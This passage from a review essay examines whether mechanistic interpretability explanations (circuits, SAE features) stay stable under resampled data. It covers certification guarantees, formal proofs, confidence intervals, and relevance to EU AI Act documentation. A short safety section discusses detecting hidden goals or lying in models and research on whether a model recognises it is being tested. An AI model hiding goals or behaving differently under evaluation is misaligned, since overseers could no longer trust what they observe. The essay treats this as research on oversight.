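*t* − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ 0.5, or equivalently *p*ʳ ≥ 1.5 − *t*

Taking logarithms and dividing by log *p*, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the largest number of edits:

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *t*) / log *p*⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The same argument applies to components certified out.

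With *p* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.95, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. A single edit can lower the vote share by at most 40 points, which leaves it above 55 percent. Two edits could lower it by 64 points. Covering more edits requires deleting more of the data in each run:

| Deletion probability *p* | Examples left per run, out of 100 | Edits covered at *t* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 1 |
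| 0.89 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 59 |

The formula allows for the worst kind of edit, and removals alone do less damage. Suppose a researcher removes four examples when *p* = 0.6. Samples from the smaller dataset have the same distribution as the 13 percent of original samples (0.6⁴) that omit all four. Less than 5 percent of the original samples voted against the component, so if all of them fell within that 13 percent, they would make up less than 39 percent of it. The component would therefore keep its majority after four removals, although the general guarantee covers only one edit.

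High vote shares alone do not guarantee stability. *CIRCUS* (2026) also counts how often each edge appears across many circuits, but it varies the pruning threshold and keeps the data fixed. It presents its counts as an empirical robustness score without formal guarantees, because a fixed list of thresholds does not meet the statistical assumptions those guarantees require.

### What stays fixed after an edit

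*Certified Circuits* states in its main theorem that every certified decision remains the same after up to *r* edits, and claims in its introduction that the whole certified circuit remains unchanged. The proof in the appendix shows only that a component certified as part of the circuit keeps a vote share above one half, which is not enough to stay certified when the threshold is 0.95.

A simple case shows that the stronger statement is false. Suppose that the algorithm always chooses a certain neuron unless the sample contains one odd photograph. If the photograph isn't in the dataset, the neuron's vote share is 100 percent and the method certifies it as part of the circuit. If the photograph is added and the deletion probability *p* is 0.6, the photograph survives in 40 percent of samples. The neuron's share then falls to 60 percent, and the method abstains. The neuron has kept its majority,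 as the proof guarantees, but one edit has removed it from the certified circuit. Deleting the photograph would add the neuron back.

The method therefore guarantees that, after up to *r* edits, more than half of the runs would still include each component certified in and exclude each component certified out. It guarantees nothing about components on which it abstained. For a component to stay certified at 0.95, *p*ʳ would have to exceed 0.95 even if all the original votes agreed. The guarantee would then cover 5 edits instead of 59 with *p* = 0.99, and none with *p* = 0.6.

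The guarantee also covers a different kind of change from the one tested in the resampling studies. It holds however the examples are edited, even into nonsense, but only if few of them change. A new sample from the same source usually replaces every example, which is far more than the guarantee allows. Experiments are still needed to measure how much a certified circuit changes between independent samples.

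### Accuracy and size on images

To test the method on image classifiers, the researchers found a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 images per class. In ResNet-101, the candidates were 3,840 channels, each responding to some visual pattern. The baseline algorithm scored the channels by their relevance to the class and kept the highest-scoring share in each block of layers. To test a circuit, the researchers set all other channels to zero and measured how often the network still recognised images of that class. They used *p* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.95, and reported each method's results at its most accurate circuit size.

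| Test images | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, certified | Channels kept, baseline | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A (photos chosen to fool classifiers) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual contexts, poses and weather) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred images) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 70% | 42% |
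| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 70% | 42% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits were more accurate and about half the size. The researchers found and tested the circuits on the same images, so the scores in the first row may be somewhat too high for both methods. ImageNet-C consists of blurred copies of those images, so that row doesn't test the circuits on new photos either. The other three rows use new images. Compared with ImageNet, the certified circuits' advantage is larger on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV but smaller on ImageNet-O.

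However, the accuracy measure has a serious weakness because it tests each circuit only on images that count as its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 1. This could explain how circuits reach 0.94 on photos of which the full network recognises only 7 percent. The ImageNet-O result supports this explanation. None of the network's possible answers is correct for those images, so a score of 0.98 must mean that circuits give their own class for objects outside it. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of the gain comes from bias towards one answer.

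The gain also depends on the scoring rule and the network. When the baseline ranked channels by average activation instead of relevance, certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.82. With a third rule, based on each channel's rank within single images, accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.82. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the certified and baseline methods differed by at most about 2 points on any of the five image sets.

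The researchers also tested whether voting alone explains the improvement. They built circuits from all channels that appeared in more than half of the same 1,000 runs. These majority-vote circuits were more accurate than the baseline, but much less accurate than the certified circuits. Leaving out channels with divided votes therefore improved accuracy beyond what voting alone achieved, at least by this measure.

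### Fewer edges in GPT-2

For GPT-2 small, the researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits from 100 prompts per task and tested them on 100 new ones. The tasks were indirect object identification, a harder version of it, and greater-than. The certified method and the baseline both reached perfect accuracy, but the certified circuits had 58, 38 and 75 percent fewer edges, respectively, and contained 12.9, 12.5 and 1.0 percent of the model's edges. On prompts with added distractions, certification improved accuracy on the harder version from 0.85 to 0.91 and made little difference on the other tasks. The researchers tried nine combinations of *p* and *t* and reported the best for each task, which gives the certified method an advantage over a baseline without these settings.

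The guarantees cover 9, 42 and 50 edits. The two larger numbers come from deleting each prompt with a probability of 0.99. With only 100 prompts, a sample then contains one prompt on average, and 37 percent of samples are empty. If an empty sample counted as a vote against every edge, no edge could get more than 63 percent of the votes, and the method could not certify any edge as part of the circuit. If an empty sample produced some default circuit, every certified edge would have to belong to that default. If the researchers redrew empty samples, the derivation above would fail, because it assumes independent deletions. For the greater-than task, the derivation requires at least 60 percent of samples to contain none of 50 replaced prompts, but only 38 percent of non-empty samples would meet that condition.

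For a dataset of this size, the claim that half of the prompts can change is hard to accept. The guarantee for 9 edits does not have this problem because it uses *p* = 0.95 and fewer than 1 percent of its samples are empty. Larger datasets also help. With 50 images per class, ResNet circuits became much worse when the researchers set the guarantee to 11 or 59 edits. With 1,000 images per class, even the circuits certified for 59 edits beat the baseline on all five image sets.

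### Overlap on new data, and cost

To test stability beyond the guarantee, the researchers searched for each class's circuit again on the shifted images and computed its Jaccard index with the ImageNet circuit. Certified circuits usually overlapped more than baseline circuits, with the largest gains on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. The certified circuits' smaller size cannot explain the higher overlap, because smaller circuits share fewer channels by chance. On ImageNet-O, the overlap varied widely between classes for both methods. The researchers made these comparisons at the circuit size where certification had its largest accuracy advantage, so the gain in overlap may be smaller at other sizes.

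The paper reports an average index of 0.973 across random seeds, which the researchers obtained by repeating the random deletions 40 times on the same images. The high score shows that 1,000 runs are enough to produce stable votes. Because the images stayed the same, it is not comparable with the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found between bootstrap datasets.

As with the bootstrap, saving each example's scores keeps the extra computation small. For one ResNet-101 class, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds with saved scores and about 1,000 seconds without them, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary search. Saved scores don't work for ACDC, because each of its tests depends on the edges already removed. Certifying an ACDC circuit would therefore take roughly 1,000 times as much computation as finding one.

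### A misleading cue in every example

The proof does not support the paper's conclusion that its circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts", because a misleading cue can also be stable. Suppose all 50 crocodile photos show water, and the algorithm chooses a water-detecting neuron whenever more than half of the photos in a sample show water. The algorithm then chooses that neuron for every random subset, so the neuron gets 100 percent of the votes. The method certifies the neuron as part of the circuit and guarantees that it will keep its majority after a small number of edits to the data.

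A cue can survive without appearing in every photo. If 40 of the 50 photos show water, the neuron still gets more than 99 percent of the votes when *p* = 0.6. If only 30 show water, the neuron gets about 84 percent and the method abstains. Certification therefore removes cues that are common enough to enter some circuits but too rare to enter nearly all of them. This fits the paper's example of digital watches, in which the removed channels mostly responded to hands and wrists, which appear in only some photos of watches.

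The method can also make the opposite error and certify the exclusion of an edge that matters only for a minority of prompts, like edge B in the earlier toy circuit. To expose either error, researchers need data that break the pattern, such as photos of crocodiles on dry land, or a separate search on the minority prompts. The method's developers warn that their guarantees hold only for a particular dataset and kind of edit, and that readers could mistake a certified circuit for a complete explanation.

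### Proofs over a continuous range of inputs

Researchers can sometimes also prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's when the input changes slightly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use verification software for small neural networks to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, for any image whose pixel values lie within a small distance of a given image. Such a proof covers infinitely many images, whereas ordinary tests check a finite number.

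The search starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the software can still prove agreement. The researchers compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on sample images instead of proofs, and ran each version 100 times per dataset. In the table, robustness is the percentage of circuits that stayed within the tolerance over the whole range of images.

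| Dataset | Robustness, ordinary tests | Robustness, proofs | Components, ordinary tests | Components, proofs | Seconds, ordinary tests | Seconds, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

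The search accepts only circuits that pass, so the 100 percent scores are guaranteed. The more informative result is that most circuits found with ordinary tests fail on some input very close to the images they passed on, and that adding a few components prevents this.

Hadad and colleagues also prove robustness to the replacement values used in patching. They keep the test images fixed and let the activations outside the circuit take any values that the network could produce on a range of inputs. Only 33 to 63 percent of circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages passed this test.

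These proofs do not cover changes to the dataset. Two sets of starting images could yield different circuits, each with a valid proof for its own images. A circuit with a proof also may not be unique. One of the paper's examples, like the small "exclusive or" network described earlier, contains two circuits that share no units but both match the network on every possible input.

The main practical limit is that current verification software cannot handle state-of-the-art models. The experiments use small image classifiers. It is also unclear which continuous range would represent harmless changes to text, because paraphrases replace one word with another, and small changes to a word's numerical representation do not correspond to such replacements.

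### Confidence intervals for a stated effect

Statistical guarantees scale better because they only require running the model on a sample of prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to define the average they want to estimate by specifying a score between 0 and 1, a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. In the main language example, the score is recovery, the share of the original logit difference that returns when the experimenter patches a circuit's clean activations into a run on the contrast input. Recovery uses the same scale as faithfulness, except that values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1.

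If a researcher fixes the number of prompts *n* in advance, the true average lies within

±√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

of the sample average with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 95 percent interval from 2,000 prompts, the margin is 0.030.

This interval is no longer valid if the researcher checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good, since each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid at every point in the experiment. The simplest version widens the margin to 0.070. A more efficient version uses a hypothetical gambler who bets, prompt by prompt, that the true average differs from a candidate value *m*. If *m* is correct, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the gambler's capital ever grows twentyfold is at most 5 percent. Any value of *m* for which the capital grows twentyfold is therefore ruled out. This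 version gives a narrower interval when recovery varies little between prompts, as it did here, and its margin was only about 0.005.

For GPT-2 small, 102 prompts were enough to establish that a 13-head circuit for indirect object identification has an average recovery of at least 0.90. A circuit of only 3 heads passed the same test after 110 prompts. The certificates are valid for both circuits, so they cannot be used to determine which one is the better explanation. Asiaee says explicitly that the method accurately estimates a stated effect but does not establish that the explanation captures the model's causal structure.

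The result also depends on the interventions chosen. In a digit classifier, Asiaee reduced a layer of 512 units to 256 and tested the smaller network by swapping the values of some units between pairs of images. The best version agreed with the original network 99.0 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but agreement fell to 68.9 percent when the chance was 50 percent.

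### Intervals that leave out the choice of components

Researchers normally compute a confidence interval for a circuit's effect as if the circuit had been chosen in advance. If they chose it because it did best on the same data, the interval will contain the true effect less often than it should. Suppose ten heads all have a true effect of 0.50, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates will be 0.58 on average, and its ordinary 95 percent interval will contain the true value only about 78 percent of the time.

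One simple correction is to measure the chosen circuit on fresh prompts. Another, which Asiaee recommends for comparisons among *K* candidates, is to divide the permitted error δ by *K*. The margin then widens slowly as candidates are added, because it grows only with the logarithm of *K*. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and so about 10¹⁸ possible circuits of 13 heads, but allowing for all of them would make the fixed-sample interval only 3.5 times as wide.

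Both corrections give a valid interval for the chosen circuit, but they don't show whether another sample would have led to the same choice. In a hypothetical example, half of all samples lead to head set X, with an effect of 0.80, and half lead to head set Y, with an effect of 0.60. Each effect is estimated with a standard error of 0.02. A researcher who finds X and tests it on fresh prompts will report about 0.80 ± 0.04, while another who repeats the whole study has an even chance of reporting about 0.60 ± 0.04. Both intervals are correct for their own head sets, but the standard deviation of the estimated effect across repetitions of the whole study is about 0.10, five times the reported standard error.

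In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 letters, each B or C, and measured how the number of Bs changed the model's preference between two answer words. They then used a greedy search to look for up to 12 attention heads responsible for the change. With eight heads, the search scored 0.039 higher than a simpler ranking on a combined measure of removing and restoring the effect (95 percent interval 0.015 to 0.065).

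Li and colleagues computed this interval from 1,000 bootstrap samples, but they state that they kept the selected heads and the replacement activations fixed. The interval therefore covers variation in the effect of those heads, but not in which heads the search selects. The selection can vary considerably. In a separate part of the study, three searches on different random orders of the letters selected 8, 7 and 6 heads, with pairwise Jaccard indices of 0.67, 0.56 and 0.86. Nine heads appeared in at least one set, and five appeared in all three. The two parts used different numerical settings, so these overlaps cannot show how much wider the interval should be.

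In another test, the researchers randomly swapped the high-count and low-count labels within pairs of prompts and reran the entire search, including the selection of heads. None of the 99 trials produced an effect as large as the one found with the real labels (*p* = 0.01). The search is therefore unlikely to produce such a large effect from meaningless labels, but the test does not show that the search would select the same heads in a new sample.

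For the interval to account for variation in which heads are selected, researchers would have to repeat the search on every bootstrap sample and measure the effect of the heads it selected, ideally on the prompts left out of that sample. Li and colleagues' greedy search tests heads jointly, so saved scores would not be enough, and each repetition would require many new runs of the model.

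## Whether instability is a reason for distrust

An explanation that changes with its data may still be correct. The case for distrusting it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about one fixed model.
2. Some changes to the data leave both the model and the question about it unchanged.
3. Explanations change materially under such changes.
4. So at least some of these explanations are wrong, incomplete or partly about the data.

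"Partly about the data" means that an explanation reflects which examples the researcher happened to use. Critics can object to every step.

### A claim about the model, or a useful summary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanations as claims about a model. They think these claims should be causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that they describe what is really in the network, whether or not that helps a reader. In their view, networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

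Paulo and Belrose draw a more modest conclusion from differences between SAEs. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model truly uses. Two useful decompositions can differ without either being wrong, just as one map can divide a city by postcode and another by school district.

This defence undermines some researchers' hope of listing every feature in a model to check, for instance, that it would never lie. That check requires a complete list. Only 42 percent of the features in one of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia-160M dictionaries reappeared in a second, so failing to find a feature for lying in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none. Finding one is more informative, because if researchers show that it is active on false statements and that changing it changes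 the model's answers, their result stands whether or not another dictionary contains it. Anyone who uses a summary to predict what the model will do is still making a claim about the model, and that claim can be false.

### Whether new data pose a new question

A dataset often defines the behaviour that a circuit is meant to explain. Méloux and colleagues accept that this is true when contrast inputs are made by adding noise. Weak noise reveals the components that respond to small changes in the input, and strong noise reveals those that respond to large ones. A researcher who changes the strength of the noise is therefore running a different experiment, and the two experiments could produce different circuits that are both right.

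This objection works for some changes to the data but not for others:

| Change | Same model? | Same question? | Why the explanation might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same source | Yes | Yes | Sampling error, or several equally good answers |
| New wording with the same meaning | Yes | Only if the claim covers all wordings | The original claim was too broad |
| New contrast inputs | Yes | Usually not | The comparison is different |
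| New text for training an SAE | Yes | Only if the dictionary is supposed to list the model's own features | The dictionary depends on the text as well as the model |
| New data for training the model | No | Same task, different model | The models may really differ |

In the middle rows, the answer depends on what the researcher claimed. A circuit found on 15 sentence templates may be a correct account of those templates. If the researcher presents it as the circuit for indirect object identification, a failure on a sixteenth template counts against that claim. Researchers can always dismiss the failure by calling the new template a new task, but then their claim covers only the templates they tested. If they do this after every failure, no experiment can refute the claim.

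Instability is the strongest reason for distrust when an explanation changes across new samples from the same source, because neither the model nor the question has changed. The clearest example is the bootstrap circuits of Méloux and colleagues, which had an average overlap of 0.56. But unless edges are exactly tied, this kind of instability can also be the easiest to reduce, by adding prompts.

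### How much has to change

An explanation usually combines many claims, and some can fail while others hold. Suppose that a circuit has 20 edges and that each reappears in 95 percent of new samples, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 reappear together is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A researcher who compares complete lists of edges would call this circuit unstable, even though each edge in it probably belongs there. The edges that vary may also matter little. In the copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the edges found in most conditions were enough to perform nearly the whole task in every model except the smallest.

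A researcher can answer the objection by pointing to a stable core only if that core exists, can do the task, and is what the researcher reports. It must also support the broader conclusion readers will draw. In Mahale's comparison of analytic choices, even the simple claim that a circuit lies in early, middle or late layers often changed. Instability therefore counts against the particular claims that change. If the same name-copying heads appear in every sample but the edges between them vary, readers have good reason to doubt the list of edges but little reason to doubt the role of the heads.

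### Several true accounts at once

Two different explanations can be compatible if each is only partly correct. Mahale cites a case, described by Lan and colleagues, in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly.

Even if this objection is right, the explanation is still incomplete, so part of the conclusion stands. Whether that matters depends on how the researcher words the claim. If two researchers find different circuits, both may be right that their circuit's edges can produce the behaviour, but at most one can be right that those edges are the only ones that do.

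For claims that exclude one another, disagreement puts a lower limit on how often a method is wrong. At most one answer is correct, and the best case is that it is the most common one:

error rate ≥ 1 − share of the most common answer

If 60 percent of samples lead to one claim and 40 percent to an incompatible one, at least 40 percent lead to a false claim. In Mahale's study, the most common claim came from 41.1 percent of the analyses, so at least 58.9 percent would be wrong if every analysis addressed the same question and only one claim could be true. Both conditions are doubtful, because the analyses used different contrast inputs and tests and produced circuits of very different sizes. This reasoning is safer when new samples are analysed with fixed settings.

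### Why stability does not establish truth

If every analysis gives the same answer, the lower limit on the error rate is zero, but their agreement sets no upper limit, because they could all share a bias. For example, the certification method can certify a neuron that detects water as part of a crocodile circuit if nearly all the crocodile photos show water.

Paulo and Belrose identify a likely real case. Balagansky and colleagues had reported positive results from matching features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection had started from the same random seed. The matches therefore probably depended on the shared seed, and might have been worse with different seeds.

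Méloux and colleagues also warn of "dead salmon" artefacts. The name comes from a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Some false positives disappear when researchers collect new data, but those caused by a flaw in the method can return every time.

How much a stability test should change a reader's mind therefore depends on where errors come from. Suppose that half of all explanations are correct and that 90 percent of the correct ones pass the test. The other figures in the first row are also made up:

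| | Errors come mostly from noise | Errors come mostly from shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect explanations that pass | 30% | 85% |
| Chance that an explanation is correct if it passes | 75% | 51% |
| Chance that an explanation is correct if it fails | 13% | 40% |

Failing a stability test is a strong reason to distrust an explanation when most errors come from noise. The result matters much less if most errors come from a shared bias, and passing then hardly raises confidence. Resampling can reveal noise, but to find a shared bias, researchers have to vary something that all their samples have in common, such as the scoring method, the seed or the background of the photos.

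### Predicting, steering and removing a behaviour

Different uses of an explanation require different parts of it to be right. The earlier "exclusive or" network, which has one perfect circuit made of A and B and another made of C and D, is a simple example.

- To predict the output, either circuit is enough.
- To force the output to 1, it is enough to add 1 to neuron A, which raises A − B + C + D above the threshold of 0.5 on every input.
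- To stop the network from computing "exclusive or", it is not enough to disable A and B, because C and D still give the right answers. An editor has to know about both circuits.

For prediction, two explanations need to agree about the model's outputs on the inputs where people will use them, but they don't need to share edges. A transfer test checks that agreement more directly than an overlap score does.

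Steering requires an intervention to have the same effect on new prompts, without harmful side effects. In the CircuitSteer experiments, changing the contrast set replaced nearly all the edges in the toxicity circuit, yet steering still reduced toxic output. Removing an ability requires more, because any route left intact may preserve it. If new samples keep producing different circuits that each do the task, this instability can be a useful warning that the model may have several routes. Anyone editing the model should then test whether the ability remains instead of relying on one circuit.

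Steering may not need a mechanistic explanation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations of SAEs. In the first, across 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. In the second, prompting and fine-tuning both steered models better than SAE features did. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, such as the themes in headlines that attract readers.

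Instability does less harm in that kind of discovery. If one dictionary lacks a feature that another contains, the researcher misses an idea. If a feature suggests a false idea, a test on new headlines can expose it. But a researcher who finds no biased concept in one dictionary should not conclude that the model is unbiased.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved towards judging methods by their practical results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it no longer tries to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and checking progress on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested,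 where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

On this approach, changes in a circuit's edges hardly matter as long as the method keeps working. That is a good reply to someone who rejects a useful intervention because the edges vary. But a proxy task also includes data, and a method that works on one set of prompts can fail on another, so pragmatic researchers still need stable effects. When Saadatinia and colleagues drew new contrast prompts from the same domain, steering against sycophancy lost most of its effect.

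### Scientific claims about mechanism

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argues that researchers have made plenty of progress towards simpler and rigorously faithful circuits. One reason to continue is that understanding a mechanism can make it much easier to work out what a model is really doing. Stability matters more for this goal than for steering, because the explanation itself is the intended result.

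An explanation has to be stable at the level of detail that the researcher claims. If the claim is that a particular edge carries the name, that edge needs to reappear when the data is resampled, but if the claim is that late heads copy the name, the edges can change as long as heads with that role reappear. Researchers should decide before resampling which changes would refute their claim. Otherwise they can describe any new circuit as another version of the same mechanism, and the claim is no longer falsifiable in the way that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require.

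A general claim can be valuable even if its details vary. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. The designers of those models could use the general idea of finding an earlier match and copying what followed it, without needing a list of the heads that do this in one particular transformer.

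Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of their scientific and practical benefits. Three of the survey's contributors, Chughtai, Miller and Saunders, had earlier shown how much faithfulness scores depend on the test procedure. They treat such problems as reasons to improve interpretability rather than abandon it. Méloux and colleagues similarly argue that the instability is large enough to undermine the current practice of reporting a single circuit, whatever its cause turns out to be.

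### Safety assurance

Safety claims are often claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden goal or a route to a dangerous ability. They also have to hold on rare inputs. An unstable search is poor evidence of absence because it may miss a second route. It is also poor evidence about rare inputs, because a circuit based on averages can leave out an edge that matters only for a few prompts.

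According to a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda does not expect interpretability to provide the strong guarantees that some people want. In the interview, he recommends a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. By that standard, an imperfect explanation can still be worth having.

A portfolio of methods adds more when the methods fail independently. If two checks each miss 20 percent of unsafe models, together they miss only 4 percent if their misses are independent, but still 20 percent if they miss the same models. Repeating one circuit search on new samples therefore adds less than it may seem to, because every run shares the method's biases. Combining the search with behavioural tests and probes is more likely to help.

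### What EU law asks for

Mahale applies the argument for distrust to the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and lending, to prepare technical documentation. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability "the obvious source" of evidence for this documentation, but the Act requires broader and more ordinary information.

Three points in the European Commission's *Annex IV* text are relevant:

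- Point 2(b) asks for the system's design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system should optimise for.
- Point 2(e) asks for an assessment of human oversight, including the technical measures that help deployers (the organisations using the system) interpret its outputs.
- Point 3 asks for information on how the system functions and how people monitor and control it, including its limitations and its accuracy for particular groups of people.

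None of these points mentions circuits, features or any other interpretability method. Mahale quotes the phrase about general logic without the words "design specifications" that introduce it. In context, a provider could probably answer much of point 2(b) by describing what its developers built and why, without reverse-engineering what the model learned. The annex also lists test reports and performance measures, which do not require access to a mechanism.

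According to the European Commission's *Article 86* text, the article covers people affected by an individual decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with some exceptions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the deployer, not the company that built the model, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of how the system contributed to the decision and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

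The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, left the wording of Annex IV and Article 86 unchanged. It lets small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. It also postponed the duty to prepare the documentation until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product law.

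Article 86 was not postponed with other parts of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page lists its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is debatable whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The Act therefore allows providers to include circuit evidence but does not require it. The documentation duty has not yet begun, so there are no mandatory filings to show whether providers will include it. Mahale generated the study's statements from circuits in GPT-2 small and did not examine real filings.

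A general circuit may also be the wrong kind of explanation for someone who wants to contest a decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which facts counted in their case. If one reasonable analysis attributes the rejection to income and another to address, the applicant does not know which to challenge. Even if a circuit is stable on average over 1,000 applicants, the explanation for one applicant's decision may not be, so an auditor would have to test the stability of that individual explanation.

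Mahale proposes a rule for any provider that does want to use circuit evidence. It is not part of EU law. The provider would:

1. list the analysis settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each;
2. publish a fixed program that turns each circuit into a written claim;
3. run every combination of settings and find the share that yields the most common claim;
4. use the claim only if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement that the assessor will accept;
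5. report the results in full, including how many analyses produced no circuit.

When α is 5, 10 or 20 percent, the most common claim needs a share of 95, 90 or 80 percent. The main claim in Mahale's study reached 41.1 percent. Even the simplest statement for an affected person reached 72.9 percent, with only two possible versions.

The rule would spare a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But the provider draws up the list, so it could leave out settings that produce disagreement. The rule also measures only whether the settings lead to the same claim. The largest circuits in Mahale's study all gave the same claim, so a provider whose settings all led to circuits of 10,000 edges would pass, even if it picked those edges at random.
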